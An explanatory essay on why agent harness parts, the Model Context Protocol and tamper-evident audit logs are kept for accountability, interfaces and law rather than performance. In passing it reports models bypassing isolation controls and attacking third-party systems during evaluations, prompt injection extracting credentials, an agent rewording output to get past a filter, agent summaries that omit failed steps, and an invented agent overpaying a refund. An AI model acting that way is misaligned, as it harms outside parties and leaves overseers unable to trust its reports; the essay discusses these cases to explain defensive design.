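# Why some hand-built parts of AI systems are kept for accountability, interfaces and regulation rather than performance

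## What does it mean to keep a hand-built part for reasons other than performance?

Most AI systems combine hand-built and learned components. People write down the behaviour of a hand-built component explicitly, as a rule, a formula, a data format or an ordinary program. A learned component, such as a neural network that turns speech into text, gets its behaviour from training or from fitting to data. Over several decades, learned components have taken over much of the work that hand-built ones used to do, mostly because they did it better. But AI agents still send requests to other software in fixed formats, many lenders still score borrowers with points tables that a clerk could add up, and engineers still put written limits around the software that steers vehicles. Performance means how well a system does its task, including its error rate, speed and running cost. The owner's reason for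 keeping a hand-built part matters because a part kept only for its performance will be replaced as soon as something performs better.

The best-known argument that hand-built parts lose in the long run is computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that within one research project the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so far more of it becomes available over a slightly longer period. Methods that can use the extra computation, which for Sutton are search and learning, then overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate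 a system and make it harder to scale.

Sutton supports his argument with several cases. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search also succeeded at Go, this time combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat entries that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors.

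The argument that structure loses to scale is a historical one, as *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, points out. The review also argues that most of the wider debate over scale and structure has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. *The Structure Gap* (2026) disputes that structure loses, arguing that a solver or a conservation law can settle infinitely many situations that no dataset covers, so a network trained on examples has to use resources to rediscover what the solver already contains. An engineer who accepts that argument keeps the solver because it works better, so the disagreement is still about performance.

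In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton compares methods only by performance, such as which system won the game or recognised more speech. He does not discuss who is responsible for a wrong result, how one company's software connects to another's, or what a law might require. Someone can therefore fully accept his argument and still have reasons to keep a hand-built part.

### Three reasons that performance does not cover

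Much of the current argument concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that runs the loop, manages what the model sees and passes on its tool calls. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word in much the same way. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) splits the harness into eight components. Planning, memory, tools and standing instructions determine what the agent can do. Sandboxing, which walls off the machine the agent works on, and the permission rules determine what it may do. The last two components check the agent's work and keep it running. The paper lists a component only if it could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost.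 A single component may well change all four, which makes it harder to say why it is kept.

An owner might keep a hand-built part because somebody has to answer for the result. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the account, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only handing over information. Transparency is not enough for accountability either, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it.

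Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition applies fairly easily to a bank or hospital that uses AI. The actor is the organisation (or a person in it), never the software. A hand-built part can give the organisation material for its explanation, such as the rule it applied or a record of what happened. If the forum cannot follow the explanation, the organisation is in trouble however accurate the system was.

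Developers may also keep a hand-built part because separate parties need it to connect their systems. An interface is an agreed form in which two parts exchange requests and results, so that an owner can replace one part without changing the other. When different companies own the two parts, neither can switch to a better form alone, because its requests would stop working at the other end. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a published interface between models and tools, for this purpose.

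Finally, a law may require the part, or require something that such a part is the easiest way to provide. Gertler and colleagues find documentation duties relevant to the harness in the EU AI Act and in laws in Colorado and South Korea, but none of these laws prescribes a common record of the harness. The owner may therefore have considerable choice about which part to use to meet a legal duty.

These reasons overlap, since a law often creates the forum that can ask the questions, but they stop applying under different conditions. The need to connect disappears once one company owns both sides of the interface, whereas a legal duty can survive for years after everyone involved has stopped seeing the point of it.

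### The replacement test

In many cases, we can tell whether a hand-built part is kept for performance by asking whether its owner would still keep it if a learned replacement did the task better at the same cost. If the owner would replace it, the part is there for performance and Sutton's argument applies to it in full. Otherwise, the owner has another reason for keeping it.

Agent builders already ask a similar question. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) asks what would happen to each piece of a harness if the model got markedly better next quarter, and how long the piece would take to remove. Lee expects later models to absorb almost all of the harness and advises teams to assume it will last about 90 days. Lee still wants an agent that acts on real customers' systems to have a short list of permitted tools, narrowly limited credentials, human approval for actions that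 change things, an audit log and a kill switch. Lee calls such outside controls necessary, but expects better-trained models to need fewer of them.

For parts that make up for a model's weaknesses, the measurements mostly support Lee. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested instruction files for a coding agent on a small artificial project with its own house rules. One set of files raised the share of successful attempts on tasks involving those rules by 66.7 percentage points under Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the tool had developed them for. Under the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the same files added 5.6 points, and the confidence interval included zero, because Sonnet 5 already followed most of the rules without them. This was a single run on an artificial project, so the exact figures matter less than the drop. *HarnessX* (2026) similarly reports that the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, consistently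 gained the most from an improved harness across three benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing on one of them.

The test is harder to apply to other parts because of the word "better". Reliability, cost and security are often part of doing the task well, so an owner who keeps a rule for reliability is keeping it for performance. An owner may require an agent to ask before it deletes files because the model sometimes deletes the wrong ones, because an auditor expects to see the rule in writing, or quite possibly for both reasons. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes the same mixture. It treats the harness as something to be governed, but it also finds that a modest model can work more dependably inside a harness that limits destructive actions and keeps a record of events.

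Security is especially hard to classify as a performance or non-performance reason, because the result of the replacement test depends on how the owner specifies the task. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised third parties' systems. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary OpenAI result, from an evaluation the company built afterwards, that the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. This is one developer's figure on one evaluation. If it holds, and the task was to find security flaws without touching anyone else's systems, the production harness greatly improved performance. If the task was only to find flaws, the harness restricted the agent for a reason outside the task.

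The fact that a hand-built part has been kept also doesn't prove that it was kept for reasons other than performance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes harness parts that compensate for a weak model, which tend to become unnecessary, from parts that organise the work, such as a limit on how much each agent has to read or a separation of roles. Parts that organise the work don't obviously become less useful as models get stronger, so an owner could keep them through many generations of models simply because they still improve performance.

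The line between hand-built and learned parts is also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search, run by a coding agent, that found harnesses that beat a hand-engineered one on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line work. Such a harness counts as a learned component even though it is made of readable strategies that developers can carry over to other models. Lee is less impressed by automatically optimised harnesses, arguing that nobody wrote the resulting structure and so no human-readable trail explains it. The two views are compatible, because a supervisor who only wants to read the rule may be satisfied with one that a search produced, while a supervisor who wants to know why somebody chose it will not.

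The most useful sign of why a part is kept is probably who would object to its removal. If only the engineers would notice, and only because results got worse, the part is there for performance. If an auditor, a regulator or a customer whose systems connect to it would object even though results had improved, there is another reason for keeping it.

### A worked example: Anthropic's Managed Agents

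Managed Agents is a hosted service, with a beta dating from April 2026, in which Anthropic runs Claude agents on long tasks for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* begins with a part that the company's engineers built and later discarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the apparent limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The engineers called this "context anxiety" and added context resets to the harness. Each reset cleared the window, started a fresh agent and gave it a structured note of the work so far and the next steps.

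Another Anthropic engineering post, on building long-running applications, explains that compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation and lets the same agent carry on, did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early. Resets did, but they required more machinery and tokens and added delay. The behaviour largely vanished with Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers dropped the resets as unnecessary. It is not always so easy to tell which parts are no longer needed. When the post's author later made radical cuts to a harness, its performance fell and nobody could tell which missing part was responsible, so the author went back to removing one component at a time.

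The rest of the redesign addressed a different problem. Anthropic had first put everything for a session into one container, a sealed software environment with its own files. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it hung, an engineer had to open it to find out why, but it often also held a customer's data, so the team in effect could not debug it. The new design separates the session, the harness and the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

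The session is now an append-only log stored outside the harness, which can add events but not rewrite earlier ones. When a harness process crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Compaction permanently discards text, and no one can be sure which details a later step will need, so the log keeps the full history and the harness can reread any part of it.

The harness calls every sandbox and tool in the same way, passing a name and an input and getting back a string of text. This makes the systems it calls interchangeable, whether they are a container on Anthropic's machines, a customer's private network or even a phone. The engineers compare this to the command programs use to read files, which has stayed the same from the disk packs of the 1970s to modern solid-state drives.

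Credentials, such as the access tokens for a customer's code repository, used to be stored in the same container as the code that Claude wrote. An attacker could get the model to reveal them by planting instructions in material the agent reads (a prompt injection). The engineers moved the tokens out of reach rather than just limiting their powers, because that would have relied on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Tokens for outside tools now stay in a secure vault, and a separate proxy fetches them and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness handles them.

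| Part | What a better model changes | Why Anthropic dropped or kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The need for them disappears | Performance only; dropped |
| Session log | Less need for it as working memory; the need for a record of events remains | Recovery from crashes (performance) and the ability to reconstruct what an agent did (answerability) |
| Tool-call interface | Very little, since customers own many of the systems at the other end | Connection |
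| Separation of credentials | A stolen token becomes more dangerous | Security, and some answerability |

The log provides only part of what accountability in Bovens's sense requires. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) presents it as a way to reconstruct a whole run afterwards, and a forum would want such a record. But the service does not supply a forum, and customers can delete a session whenever they like, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Because the service stores conversation history, it does not currently qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms or for the agreement that US health-privacy law (HIPAA) requires of firms handling patient data. Law affects the design mainly through customers' obligations. Customers who must control where their data goes can run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, which the tool-call interface makes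 possible.

Of these hand-built parts, the separation of credentials is the hardest to distinguish from a part kept for performance. If the task includes not leaking a customer's keys, the vault improves performance, and a model that never fell for a prompt injection would weaken the case for it. Customers would probably still want the vault, because they can check that a key was never in the sandbox but have no comparable way to check that a model will always resist a cleverly worded instruction. The vault also helps track which end user an agent was acting for, which matters when somebody has to answer for the action.

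Anthropic kept the log, the interface and the vault without slowing the system down. Under the old design, every session waited for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the pending events from the log, and a container starts only when a tool call needs one. In Anthropic's own measurements, the median delay before the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile delay fell by more than 90%. However, Anthropic compared two hand-built designs and did not test a learned substitute for any of these parts. The claim that they would be kept even if a learned substitute were available therefore rests on the engineers' stated intention to build interfaces that outlast any particular harness.

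## Why do AI agents still reach tools through hand-written interfaces?

Anthropic's engineers kept the tool-call interface in Managed Agents largely because customers own many of the systems it connects to. Other developers have tried several ways to avoid such interfaces, and some of these are cheaper or more accurate. One such interface is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 and many companies now implement.

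### One tool call, step by step

MCP covers the messages between a client, which is part of the agent's software, and a server, which offers tools such as a database search or a weather lookup. The model contacts the server only through the client.

In the Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (July 2026), the client first requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. In the specification's example, the schema for "get_weather" requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code. A tool can also have an output schema, in which case the server must return results that fit it.

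Most clients then put these descriptions in the model's context window. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the weather tool and supplies the location. The client sends the server the tool's name and the location in JSON, a text format that labels each value so programs can read it. The server finds the answer however its owner has chosen and returns a few words of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and a marker showing whether the call failed. The client passes the text to the model, which can answer the user or make another call.

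The server reports failures in two ways, because a model can easily fix some mistakes but not others. If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error. If the request is well formed but the tool can't act on it, perhaps because a departure date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass that explanation on so the model can correct the date and try again. If a tool needs something from the user partway through, such as a GitHub username, the server returns the question, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached.

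People wrote all of this in advance except the model's choice of tool and arguments. A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), serves the same purpose for requests from one agent to another.

### What direct tool calls cost

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes two ways that direct tool calls waste tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. First, most clients load every tool definition at the start, so an agent connected to thousands of tools may process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request. Second, the results of each call pass through the model. If a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again in the next call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and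 the model may make copying mistakes.

Anthropic's remedy is to let the model write a program. The client presents each tool as a file of code. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a short script, which runs in a closed environment. The script passes the transcript straight from one tool to the other, so the model never has to read it. Anthropic reports a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, but the figure comes from a worked example, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it was measured. The saving also depends heavily on how many unused tools the agent had loaded, so an agent with five tools has much less to gain.

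Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had published the same idea in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai converted MCP tools into a programming library and found that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they wrote code against it. They suggest this is because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but few tool calls, and those were contrived. If so, the JSON format suits the software that receives the calls better than it suits the model.

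Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, extended the method to the company's whole API, the set of more than 2,500 operations that outside programs can request. A server with one tool per operation would need 1.17 million tokens of definitions, which is more than the most advanced models can take in at once. Carey's server has two tools, one for searching the list of operations and one for running code, and their definitions take about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare reports a 99.9% reduction, but that counts only tool definitions. The model still has to write the code and read the search results, so the reduction on a whole task must be smaller.

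Using fewer tokens would be little help if the model made more wrong calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark, with each model making the same calls in JSON and in a Python script. Scripts did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each gained 10.6 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote out the symbol for a line break instead of starting a new line, which crashed any script longer than one line. The paper presents this as a fault of older models, but that can't be quite right, because GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which doesn't have the fault.

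Scripts also did better on large jobs. On chains of 12 or more calls, they scored 18.8 points higher. When a task required many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls at around 70, while its scripts issued all 100. But the margin of error for a single model on the main test was about 4 or 5 points, so many of the gains for individual models could be noise. The tests also used stand-in tools that returned only the arguments they received. In the chains, the model worked out each intermediate value itself and passed it on, which it couldn't do if the next step depended on a record in a customer's database.

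Cloudflare kept hand-written interfaces, as did Patel and colleagues, and both changed only the form of the model's requests. Cloudflare's two tools are MCP tools with names and input schemas, and Patel and colleagues generated their Python functions from the benchmark's schemas.

### Do fixed formats make models less accurate?

Rigid formats might also harm accuracy directly by making models reason worse. The argument over this began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), from a team at Appier, which reported that strict formats hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help with classification. When models answered in ordinary language and converted the answer afterwards, most did nearly as well as with no format.

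*Say What You Mean*, written by Kurt for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, disputed the evaluations. An independent re-test on dylancastillo.co, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepted much of this reply. It found that poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the loss for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model .txt had re-examined, but concluded that structured output can still reduce performance.

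Later work tries to find where the harm comes from. A developer can simply ask for JSON in the prompt, or can also enforce it through constrained decoding. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format and picks from the rest:

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

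Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the last term is 1 for a valid token and 0 otherwise. The method checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it can lead a model to produce text that would be unlikely without the constraint.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. All six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy on average on the reasoning tasks. In the main comparison, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it with software lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent models that their makers offer only as a service, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano did much worse when software enforced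 formats other than JSON.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to enforcement instead. In its tests, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. These results probably conflict less with those of Lee and colleagues than they seem to. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and in Lee and colleagues' averages enforcement also lowered that model's accuracy fairly little, by about 2 points across four formats. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

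*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcing an output format consistently improves results, as long as the prompt asks for the same format. Its theoretical argument is that enforcement then excludes only invalid answers. But it also found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating reasoning from formatting, either by formatting a finished answer in a second pass or by letting the model think before it writes the formatted version.

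I would expect the cost for a tool call to depend mostly on the size of the model.

 

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) explains why rigid schemas affect small models most. These models may need to write out partial sums or intermediate decisions, and a rigid schema forces them to do so inside field names and quoted strings that people designed for software. Following the schema can be a substantial part of the task for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

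A valid format also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Each of the 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema on three models changed value accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most.

In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when models chose tools in plain language instead of JSON. A replication on 14 models, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), supports the approach. But the method also moves the choice of tool into a separate model step, so dropping JSON may account for only part of the 18.4-point gain.

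All of these tests concern how the model expresses its request to the client. MCP governs the next stage, between client and server, where ordinary software can write the JSON. The specification lets clients present tools to the model however they choose, so a developer who believes that writing JSON makes the model perform worse can let it write plain language or code and still send the server a standard request.

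### The command-line dispute

Some developers have dropped MCP altogether. An agent with access to a command line, where users run programs by typing commands, can already use many tools. In *Code execution with MCP*, a blog note on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) reported that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries were more effective.

By early 2026 this view was common enough that Charles Chen, who works at the software company Motion, wrote *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* in reply. He agrees with the critics that programs such as git and curl appear so often in training data that a model needs no description of them, and he would always prefer the command line for these. Motion at first ignored vendors' MCP products and wrote small wrappers around ordinary web APIs. Chen also thinks MCP is probably unnecessary when the server runs on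 the same machine as the agent.

Chen disagrees about programs that a company writes for itself. The model has never seen these programs, so it has to read instructions, which end up containing much the same information as an MCP schema. It can read the help text one command at a time, but Chen argues, without offering measurements, that a complex task will lead it through most of the text anyway, over more turns. Cloudflare's figures suggest that reading on demand greatly reduces how much the model has to read when the catalogue is very large, though Cloudflare achieved that reduction inside MCP.

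Chen's stronger argument is that a company can run one central MCP server, where each employee signs in with their own account and the sensitive keys stay on the server. When an engineer leaves, the company revokes one token. The company can also see which tools people use and which fail, and it can update the server once instead of asking everyone to install a new version.

Most of these advantages come from having a central server, so an ordinary web API behind a company login could provide them too. MCP's added advantage is that Claude Code, Codex, VS Code Copilot and other agents can already connect without custom work.

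Four of MCP's maintainers, from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave a similar answer at a summit in New York in April 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), they accepted that command lines can work well for local tasks that a user supervises. Clare Liguori of AWS said the value for companies lies in having a "control point", where a request is clearly marked as coming from an agent and the company can apply its own rules. The maintainers have an interest in the protocol's success, but their concession about local work matches Chen's. Carey adds that a command line has a much broader attack surface than a sandbox.

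| How the agent reaches the tool | What the model writes | What people still specify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MCP call | Tool name and arguments, usually in JSON | Descriptions, schemas and the protocol | Definitions and results fill the context |
| Code run against MCP tools | A script | The same schemas and protocol | A secure place to run the code |
| Command line | A shell command | The program's commands and help text | Shell access, and often keys on every user's machine |

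A developer working alone on one machine controls both the agent and the tools, watches the work and already holds the credentials. That developer can replace MCP with something faster without anyone objecting, so the choice depends on performance, and MCP often performs worse than the alternatives. In an organisation with many users, the security team and the owners of the connected systems would object to removing MCP, even if the agent ran faster without it.

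### Why an interface can last without being the best one

A good interface specifies what a part does and hides how it does it. The owner of a weather server can change data suppliers or rewrite the program, and agents can keep using the tool if its name, arguments and results stay the same. MCP's guidance on tools that need to remember something between calls follows this principle. A shopping tool, for example, can return an identifier for a basket, which the model passes back when it adds an item. The guidance recommends identifiers that reveal nothing about the server's internal structure, because otherwise people may start to parse or guess them.

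Hiding the internals lets each owner replace their part independently. Cloudflare began with separate MCP servers for individual products, then built the two-tool server for everything without requiring changes to the agents that use it. An agent's owner can also switch to a better model without asking Cloudflare. Two learned components trained to exchange numbers with each other would be much harder to replace independently, since replacing one could mean retraining the other.

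An interface also becomes more useful as more people support it. Before MCP, connecting agents to tools usually meant writing a custom integration for each pair, so 20 agents and 500 tools could require up to 10,000 integrations. If every agent and tool implements the same protocol, 520 implementations are enough. A rival interface starts without that support, so it has to be much better to persuade many separate companies to pay to switch.

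The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has that advantage. Its main software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and the TypeScript and Python kits have each passed 1 billion total downloads, according to the 28 July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The post also includes a more direct measure of use from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, which reports that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. That is one company's figure in a launch announcement, so it is weak evidence about the average firm.

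### The revision of 28 July 2026

Wide support also makes an interface hard to change. The July 2026 revision of MCP, the largest since the protocol's launch, removes sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the client could then attach a session identifier to later requests. A company running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or keep the session data in a shared store, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate.

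Under the new rules, every request is self-contained. It carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a tool needs to remember a shopping basket, the request includes the basket's identifier as an ordinary argument, visible to the model. The request's header also includes the tool's name, so the software that directs network traffic can route a call without reading its body.

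The simplification has drawbacks. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of the mechanism for resuming a broken response, so a client that loses its connection midway must send the whole request again. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, point out that some companies relied on the session to carry the caller's identity and permissions, which must now come with each request or from a durable system. Their example is a fictional composite company with around 50 server endpoints, about seven of them for a single product, and no list of who owns each one.

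The Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript developers describes a single endpoint that accepts both the old and the new kinds of request. With such an endpoint, server owners don't have to wait for every client to upgrade, so clients and servers can still be replaced independently while the interface itself is changing.

The maintainers also adopted a rule for retiring features. They had previously added request batching in March 2025 and removed it that June with no deprecation period. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires a deprecated feature to stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days for an active security risk. When the period ends, the feature stays until they decide to remove it.

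Four features, including logging, entered this process in July, so no revision released before 28 July 2027 can drop them. Delimarsky gives a three-month notice period for an older method of connecting to servers, but the release post gives a year. Sessions were removed in a single revision without a notice period, so developers who relied on them depend on software that still supports the earlier version.

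The twelve-month wait before a deprecated feature can be removed is a compromise. Some large implementers described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt", while Delimarsky wanted time for at least two six-month release cycles, one for the development kits and one for the people who build on them. Twelve months is still slow by the standards of agent software. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* advises teams to assume that a harness will last about 90 days, so a team that followed it could rebuild its harness four times within the twelve months.

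### Would an integrated design win?

According to a well-known argument in business strategy, products built on shared interfaces lose while performance falls short of what customers need, because a company that designs all the parts together can adjust each one to suit the others, while a company that assembles standard parts is limited to what the interface allows. Once performance exceeds what customers need, they care more about flexibility and price, and products built from standard parts win.

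On this argument, integrated designs should be winning now, because agents still make many mistakes. In the main test by Patel and colleagues, no model completed more than 88% of the tasks correctly by either method. Coding agents fit the prediction fairly well, since one developer controls the agent, the files and the programs, and people have been quickest to drop MCP there.

The prediction holds less well across company boundaries, because an integrated design needs one company to control both ends, and no agent maker owns all the databases, code repositories and sales systems that its customers use. Agent makers have also obtained much of the available gain without integration. Anthropic and Cloudflare changed how the model writes its requests but kept the protocol, so a fully integrated rival could offer less additional improvement.

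Better models could also weaken the case for a shared interface. If a model could read any company's documentation and write a correct request the first time, custom integrations would take almost no work, and avoiding them would no longer be a reason to share a protocol. Carey's server does part of this, since the model searches a description of 2,500 operations and writes its own calls. But that description is itself an explicit specification, and the user must still sign in there and approve what the agent may do.

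## What do audit logs provide, and who requires them?

An audit log is a durable record of events that lets people reconstruct what happened. A company that sends its agents' requests through a central server has an obvious place to keep one. The law requires some organisations to keep one, whether or not it helps their agents work better.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose a company's agent looks up customer records, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The recipient later reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this case to work out what an investigator needs from the log. It should record which agent sent the email, which employee it was acting for, which permission covered the action, and each step's inputs, outputs and timing. If the log records only that the agent queried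 the database, without the query or the results, the investigator can't tell whether the disclosed information came from there.

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, a company may require an employee to approve any email containing customer data before an AI agent sends it. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent followed that rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: compliance, violation and undecidable.

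Logs also need to include failed steps. A filter might have blocked the agent's first draft of an email before the agent reworded it and an employee approved the new version. A log of only successful actions wouldn't show the investigator whether the agent was fixing a mistake or trying to get past the filter. It can also be hard to record whom an agent was acting for. If one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside add-on to call another system, an entry that names only the second agent identifies the caller but not who started the task.

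Most developers already collect traces to find faults. A trace records the steps of a run and how long each took. Nwodo and Garg point out that developers typically keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time. That is reasonable for debugging, because a serious fault will probably recur in another run. But a complaint concerns a particular email, and the trace of that run may not have been kept.

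Traces can still help an auditor. The July 2026 revision of MCP standardised a place for a trace identifier, a label that follows a request from one system to the next. Nwodo and Garg recommend copying it onto every audit record so that a company can match records from separate systems. They also want the gateway, the software that screens requests before they reach a tool, to write its own records, because the tool never receives the requests that the gateway refuses and so can't log them. These refusals are often the most important events for security.

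An agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for an audit log. The model writes the summary as it writes any other text, so it may leave out a failed attempt or report a step that never finished. In an audit log, ordinary software writes each entry as the event happens. The summary may still help an investigator find the right part of a long log.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

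The investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. One common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

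Here $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's hash, $\|$ joins them, and $H$ is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. In this invented example, an agent handles a refund for an employee named Dana. Real hashes are much longer than four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
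| 1 | 09:14:02. Refund agent, for Dana, reads order 5512 under the "read orders" permission. Result: customer paid £400. | 0000 | a71c |
| 2 | 09:14:09. Dana approves a refund of £40 on order 5512. | a71c | 3f90 |
| 3 | 09:14:11. Refund agent, for Dana, refunds £400, citing the approval in entry 2. Result: payment sent. | 3f90 | d25e |

The agent paid ten times what Dana approved. Someone could try to hide this by changing £40 to £400 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculated the hash of entry 2 would then get 8b17, which doesn't match the stored 3f90. The forger could replace the stored hash with 8b17, but entry 3 would still contain 3f90 as its previous hash. Updating entry 3 to match would change its hash too, so the forger would have to rewrite every later entry.

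Someone who controls the whole log can easily change an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. An auditor can detect the forgery from the chain only if they have a later hash, such as d25e, that the forger can't change. The company could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night, or sign entries with a secret key that the log's administrators don't have.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, changes leave no sign. Level 1 covers logs that software can add to but not rewrite or reorder, much like the session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents. Hash chains are level 2. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the earlier approaches the paper surveys have any protection that reveals tampering.

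Even an intact chain doesn't prove that its entries were true when the software wrote them. If the payment system reported success but the payment failed, the chain preserves the false report. It also can't prove that the log is complete. An agent that paid customers without going through the logging software would leave no entry, and the chain would look normal. Someone could also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter, valid chain, unless an outsider already had the hash of a deleted entry. Signing the log after a complaint arrives doesn't help much because, as Nian and colleagues note, the signature can't show that the record was unaltered before then.

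### What *Auditable Agents* measured

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable unless someone can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. They define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. This is narrower than Bovens's definition, which also requires a forum that can impose consequences.

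The paper sets five conditions for a proper audit. The record must let an auditor recover each relevant action, cover the whole run (including retries and approvals), contain enough to decide whether the agent followed the rules, trace responsibility back to whoever started the task, and be protected against tampering. Developers can work towards these conditions by scanning code for gaps before deployment, enforcing rules by checking and recording actions as the agent runs, or recovering what happened afterwards from the surviving evidence. They need all three approaches, because a scan can't show what an agent will do, and an investigator can't recover a field that left no trace. The paper includes a test of each approach.

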